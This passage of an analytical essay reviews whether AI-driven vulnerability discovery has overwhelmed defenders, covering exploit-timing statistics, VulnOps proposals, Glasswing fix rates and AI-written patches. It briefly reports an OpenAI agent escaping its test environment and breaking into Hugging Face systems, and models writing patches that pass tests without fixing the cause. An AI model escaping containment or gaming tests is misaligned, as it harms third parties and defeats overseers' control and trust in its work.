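Adkins and Evron's deadline passed at the end of February 2026. The most dramatic evidence in their favour comes from Zero Day Clock, whose call to action Adkins, Evron and Schneier all signed. Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* gives a median time to exploit of 771 days for flaws from 2018, 68 days for 2021, about 5 days for 2023 and zero for 2025. Taken at face value, these figures mean that defenders had lost their time to patch before the deadline arrived.

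Much of this collapse may come from the way the site counts flaws. It groups them by the year in their CVE number and includes only those that attackers have exploited. If attackers exploit five of each year's flaws within a week and another six after two years, a count taken after six months includes only the first five, and the median is under a week. A count taken much later includes all eleven, and the median is two years. Recent years would therefore show shorter medians even if attackers had not become any faster. The site lists this bias among its limitations. As of May, its figures for 2026 also rested on just 44 flaws.

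jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) raises further problems. Hardly anyone systematically recorded exploitation in 2018, and the date of a CVE entry is often not the date when the flaw became public, so a late entry can make an ordinary flaw look like a zero-day. The site counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB, the commercial database that the blog's author works on, had 89. The author has a rival product and an open dislike of Schneier, but the point about dates doesn't depend on either.

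VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, supplies about three-quarters of the Clock's exploitation dates but gets a much milder result. It groups flaws by when evidence of exploitation first appeared, whatever their age. Garrity reported that by this method the median time to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The share of exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication fell from about 29% to 23%.

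Garrity's most useful figure for testing the forecast is the number of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. It was roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, against comparison figures of 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. If AI had made exploitation fast enough to overwhelm defenders, this number should have jumped. The 2026 figure may still rise a little, because evidence of attacks often surfaces late.

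*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded software flaws (CVEs) by 13 November 2026, more than twice the 48,150 that another tracker recorded for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also says that the share of flaws that are exploited has stayed at about 1.4%, which means the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too.

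The share of flaws exploited had fallen before it steadied. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts it at 1.9% in the first half of 2025 and 1.4% a year later. The number of exploited flaws grew but did not double. It reached 495 in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while new CVEs grew by 45%. If the share held at 1.4% until mid-November, attackers had by then begun exploiting about 1,400 flaws in 2026. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, counted 884 for the whole of 2025. That would mean exploitation accelerated sharply after June, even though the share stayed the same.

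Google's threat analysts also saw an increase, counting 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google*. That is about two-thirds more per month. The analysts attributed the rise mainly to attackers writing exploits for already patched flaws, rather than to new zero-days, and thought AI might be making this easier. This fits the essay's warning about time to patch better than its warning about unknown flaws.

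The prediction that AI would break cyber defence by the end of February 2026 was wrong. Four months after the deadline, attackers were exploiting about as many flaws within a month of publication as they had two years earlier. *AI at the Gates*, a sympathetic article on the August post, says that Adkins and Evron admitted the date was arbitrary. They were more accurate about the flood of vulnerabilities, which arrived within the 12 months Adkins had mentioned when she introduced the post.

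The worst period so far was October 2026, when a run of critical disclosures became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He noted that emergency responders were strained, but wrote that this "seems like the system working".

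## The proposals for defenders and how they have fared

Adkins and Evron's August post lists measures a company could start immediately, mostly without AI. The October essay describes how AI might change defence over a longer period, in four phases that all depend on finding and repairing flaws.

In the post, Adkins and Evron advised companies to shrink their "attack surface", which is everything an attacker could try to break into. A clinic, for example, could switch off the photo upload if patients hardly use it. They told buyers to value resilience over features, for example by asking for software that can be patched while it is running. They also recommended deception, which works whatever tool the attacker uses. A common form is a fake password that no employee would need, so any attempt to use it reveals a break-in. They also wanted customers to form coalitions, because a vendor may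 listen to a thousand clinics even if it ignores one.

Much of this advice helps even against undiscovered flaws. By May 2026, Linux developers were similarly removing code from the Linux kernel because they worried about AI-driven vulnerability research, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

### AI as the researcher's tool

In the essay's first phase, AI does for vulnerability research what the program IDA Pro did for reverse engineering, the work of figuring out how software functions without its makers' help. Adkins and colleagues wrote that reverse engineering was slow manual work until tools like IDA Pro opened it to many more people. They expected AI to spread the same way. Experts would first control it with scripts, then automate whole workflows, and eventually people with much less training could use it. The experts would have more time for problems that need creativity.

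Much of this has happened. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in an academic test called CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. It also announced the service, OSS Scanner, which is free to open-source projects that sign up.

The comparison with IDA Pro is imperfect because IDA Pro helps a person study a program, while an AI agent can produce hundreds of claims that somebody has to check. The maintainers of the Linux kernel saw security reports rise from two to ten a week. Most of the early reports described bugs that AI had made up, but by spring 2026 all of them described real bugs. The maintainers then wasted less time on false reports but had more bugs to fix.

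### VulnOps

VulnOps takes its name from DevOps, a way of working in which programmers and the staff who run their software continuously release small changes through a largely automated process. Under VulnOps, a company would have AI search its software for flaws all year, instead of hiring testers for a week each year. Adkins and colleagues thought a company could use a commercial service or build its own system. They described how flaws would be found but hardly mentioned repairs, so they were assuming that a company could fix whatever it found.

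The idea spread mainly through *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*, a briefing for security chiefs that Evron led after Anthropic announced Mythos. The SANS Institute (2026), a training organisation that co-published the briefing, says that more than 60 people contributed, including Adkins and Schneier, and over 250 security chiefs reviewed it, all in a single weekend. The draft came out on 14 April 2026 and the final version on 1 May. Evron said that security chiefs "needed it now, not when it was perfect", and the briefing repeats the essay's mistaken figure of four hours for the DARPA contest.

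It sets out 11 priority actions:

| Action | Start | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Have AI agents review the organisation's own code | This week | Ongoing |
| Require security staff to use AI agents | This week | Ongoing |
| Protect those agents from attack | This month | 45 days |
| Create a group that can approve new defences quickly | This week | 6 months |
| Prepare for a constant stream of patches | This week | 45 days |
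| Update risk estimates and reports | This week | 45 days |
| List all systems and shut down unneeded ones | This month | 90 days |
| Strengthen networks and accounts | This month | 6 months |
| Set up decoys for attackers | Next 90 days | 6 months |
| Automate the response to break-ins | Next 90 days | 12 months |
| Set up a permanent VulnOps function | Next 6 months | 12 months |

The proposals to use decoys and shut down unneeded systems come from the August post, and VulnOps comes from the essay. The writers admitted that the timetable might be unrealistic. They suggested several tools for the code reviews, including OpenAnt, a free tool from Evron's company Knostic. OpenAnt, which was available by 2026, is the kind of tool the essay had called for.

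The writers also admitted that two of their recommendations conflict. Organisations should patch faster, but they should also wait before installing an update, in case an attacker has tampered with it. This happened in 2024, when an attacker hid a backdoor in official releases of xz-utils, a widely used compression tool, so the people at risk were those who updated promptly. The briefing only calls for "nuance". The Cloud Security Alliance's *The VulnOps Operating Model*, a longer guide from later in 2026, is more helpful. It recommends deciding case by case, according to how trustworthy the source is and whether attackers are already using the flaw, then installing the update on a few machines first, with an automatic way to undo it.

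The Alliance's publications give different origins for VulnOps. The briefing credits Adkins, Evron and Schneier with introducing it, and the later guide credits them with coining the word. But *VulnOps: Vulnerability Management in the Age of AI*, a note from the Alliance's research arm dated 4 May 2026, treats the label as years older. If the note is right, the essay popularised an existing term.

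The note also changed the emphasis, defining the task as managing a continuous flow of flaws and arguing that the limit is how fast an organisation can fix them rather than find them. It proposes measuring how long a verified fix takes, how often patches fail, and how many findings arrive compared with the number fixed. The later guide turns the last measure into an "absorption rate", the number of findings resolved over 30 days divided by the number confirmed in the same period.

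A hospital group that confirms 40 flaws in a month and resolves 30 has an absorption rate of 0.75, and its backlog grows by 10. If it searches less the next month, confirms only 25 and again resolves 30, the rate rises to 1.2 even though it is resolving flaws no faster. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore wants organisations to also report how much they searched, along with how many patches broke something and how many flaws came back.

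The National Vulnerability Database, which many organisations use to decide what to patch, has reached a similar limit. NIST, the US standards agency, runs the database and adds severity scores and other details to CVE entries. It processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than the year before, and still couldn't keep up. In April 2026 it restricted full analysis to flaws that attackers are known to have used, software the federal government uses, and software covered by an executive order on cyber security. Organisations now have to assess many of the other flaws themselves.

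VulnOps can also create risks. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent undergoing a test escaped its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Alliance warned that agents searching a company's live systems could do something similar, and recommended having a tested way to cut them off. The briefing allowed 12 months for VulnOps, until spring 2027, so it is too early to say how many organisations will meet that deadline.

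### Whether repairs keep up

The best public evidence on this comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. The project gave selected companies and open-source maintainers access to Mythos so they could fix their own software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and records its findings in a public ledger.

VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger of 2 November and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in the previous two months, while Anthropic's total of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000.

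Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for the same day gives a higher figure of 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or 12%. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, but only 217 of the 629 have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The 12% is therefore the better estimate of how much maintainers have repaired, though it still leaves about seven in eight reports without a patch.

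An earlier version of the dashboard, quoted in a message on the site of Openwall (2026), makes it possible to see the trend:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws with a patch doubled. Between the two dates, maintainers released about 15 patches for every 100 additional reports. Some of the backlog may not need fixing, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and warns that they may include false alarms. Anthropic also points out that patches take a long time to write, so they lag behind reports.

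Some of VulnCheck's other criticisms are weaker. It compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws, but nobody has checked most of those. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94% to be real, a figure that includes flaws maintainers already knew about or didn't intend to fix. VulnCheck also took some 1,700 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates are evidence of poor sorting and made extra work for maintainers, but they don't show that anyone else found the flaws first.

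VulnCheck also can't count the flaws that Glasswing's partners fix in their own products. In a single release, Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws that Mythos found in Firefox. Its staff had to put other work aside to do this, and a small open-source project may have nobody to reassign.

VulnCheck's claim about the burden on maintainers is better supported. In October, Anthropic wrote that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate" its findings, and that it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 25 published reports that the curl project had assessed by early November, 19 didn't describe vulnerabilities and the other 6 described minor ones. Those results are much worse than the outside firms' 94% would suggest, though they come from a single project.

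Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that checks every flaw before reporting it. He wrote that 80% of its 120 findings now have fixes. This suggests that maintainers fix more flaws when someone else has already checked them, though he was describing his own service and may have chosen easier projects.

Users also take time to install finished patches. The Alliance's guide cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43. They also have more patches to install. Microsoft fixed about 200 flaws in its June 2026 update and 974 in September's, an increase it attributed to its own use of AI. As vendors find more flaws, clinics have more patches to install, and AI has so far done much less to speed up installation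 than discovery.

### Repair before release

Continuous discovery/continuous repair would avoid the installation problem for new flaws. Many software companies already build and test each change automatically. In the essay's third phase, AI would also look for vulnerabilities during that process and repair them. It would add the booking software's missing check before any clinic received the program, so clinics would not have to install a patch for it later.

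Adkins and colleagues suggested starting with supplier checks. Large organisations often assess a supplier's security before buying, and they could also have AI test the product and make the purchase depend on the result. This is a cautious first step, because a mistaken result might delay a contract but wouldn't break any software. The testing also gives suppliers a commercial reason to find flaws in their products before buyers do.

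Companies can already buy parts of this system. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a product that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. In August 2026 Anthropic made its stronger Mythos 5 model available for the scans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Popa and Flynn's *Introducing CodeMender* (2025) announced Google's repair agent two days before the essay appeared. Google had already used the agent to send patches to several important open-source projects, which accepted many of them. But SecurityBrief US reported that people reviewed every patch before Google submitted it.

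A 2026 study supports the need for that review. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password asked two leading models to patch six serious flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Few patches met that standard. The models often blocked only some ways of exploiting a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers concluded that highly automated repair was, for now, more likely to do damage than to fix a known flaw.

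The researchers chose complicated flaws and gave the models information of varying accuracy, so their results may understate how well models patch simple flaws. The best systems in DARPA's contest did better, getting about one patch in five or six wrong. Even that error rate would be too high for a company that releases AI-written patches without checking them.

In a 2026 talk, Adkins and Four Flynn, one of the two people who had introduced CodeMender, described Google's "journey to zero vulnerabilities within two years". Google is better placed than most companies to pursue this aim because it controls so much of its own code. In April, Schneier called vulnerability-free code "an impossible goal", though he thought AI might remove all the flaws that are easy to find, and that very good AI could come close to removing the rest.

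Mathematical proof offers stronger assurance than testing because it can rule out a type of failure for every input up to a given size, not just the inputs someone tries. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written security proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. A computer can check each proof, and in some cases Claude had to fix bugs before the proof would work. Such work used to take an enormous amount of expert labor. For example, experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of one operating system.

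These proofs are the best evidence so far that AI can make software safer as well as find its flaws. But each proof covers only the property someone chose to prove. The booking company could prove that memory errors never crash its software and still let a stranger upload a program instead of a photograph.

### The self-healing network

In the essay's last phase, the clinic's own AI agents would find the missing check in the installed software, then write a patch and install it. Adkins and colleagues saw this as an extension of how open-source software is already maintained, since outsiders can repair it because the code is public. For commercial products, the AI would often have to work without the source code, and the clinic would need some way to test the patch.

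The Alliance's guide is much more cautious than the essay. It allows an organisation to make its own temporary fix as an emergency measure when the vendor has no patch and attackers are active. The organisation should first review the legal and technical risks, and revisit the fix once the official patch arrives.

Adkins and colleagues raised most of the objections themselves. The clinic's patch might not work, and the clinic is less able to check than the company that wrote the software. The patch might also clash with the company's next update. If the patch scrambled the appointment records, the company could blame the clinic for altering the product, while the clinic could blame the company for selling it with a flaw. The clinic might break its contract before repairing anything, because many business software licences forbid customers to reverse engineer a product or test its security.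 The same clauses could obstruct the supplier checks that the essay recommends as a first step.

Schneier returned to these questions in April 2026, writing on his blog, Schneier on Security, that software licences would have to change because vendors currently decide when patches appear. He argued that any solutions for compatibility, liability and the right to repair are "the realm of policy, not tech".

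Schneier is right about liability and licences. A law could let customers repair software they have paid for and settle who pays when a repair goes wrong. But compatibility is at least partly a technical problem, and no law can make a faulty patch work. Schneier didn't claim that one could, and he expresses doubts about AI-written patches in the same piece.

An anonymous reader added that organisations in safety-critical fields can't install a fix as soon as they have it, because each change must go through a long approval process. The reader expected the rules to change, but only over years, and thought attackers would have a big advantage until then.

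For old software that AI can't reliably patch, Schneier suggested that AI could continuously inspect incoming data and block attacks before they reach the vulnerable program. He considered this less transformative than automatic patching, but a clinic could do it without changing the vendor's code.
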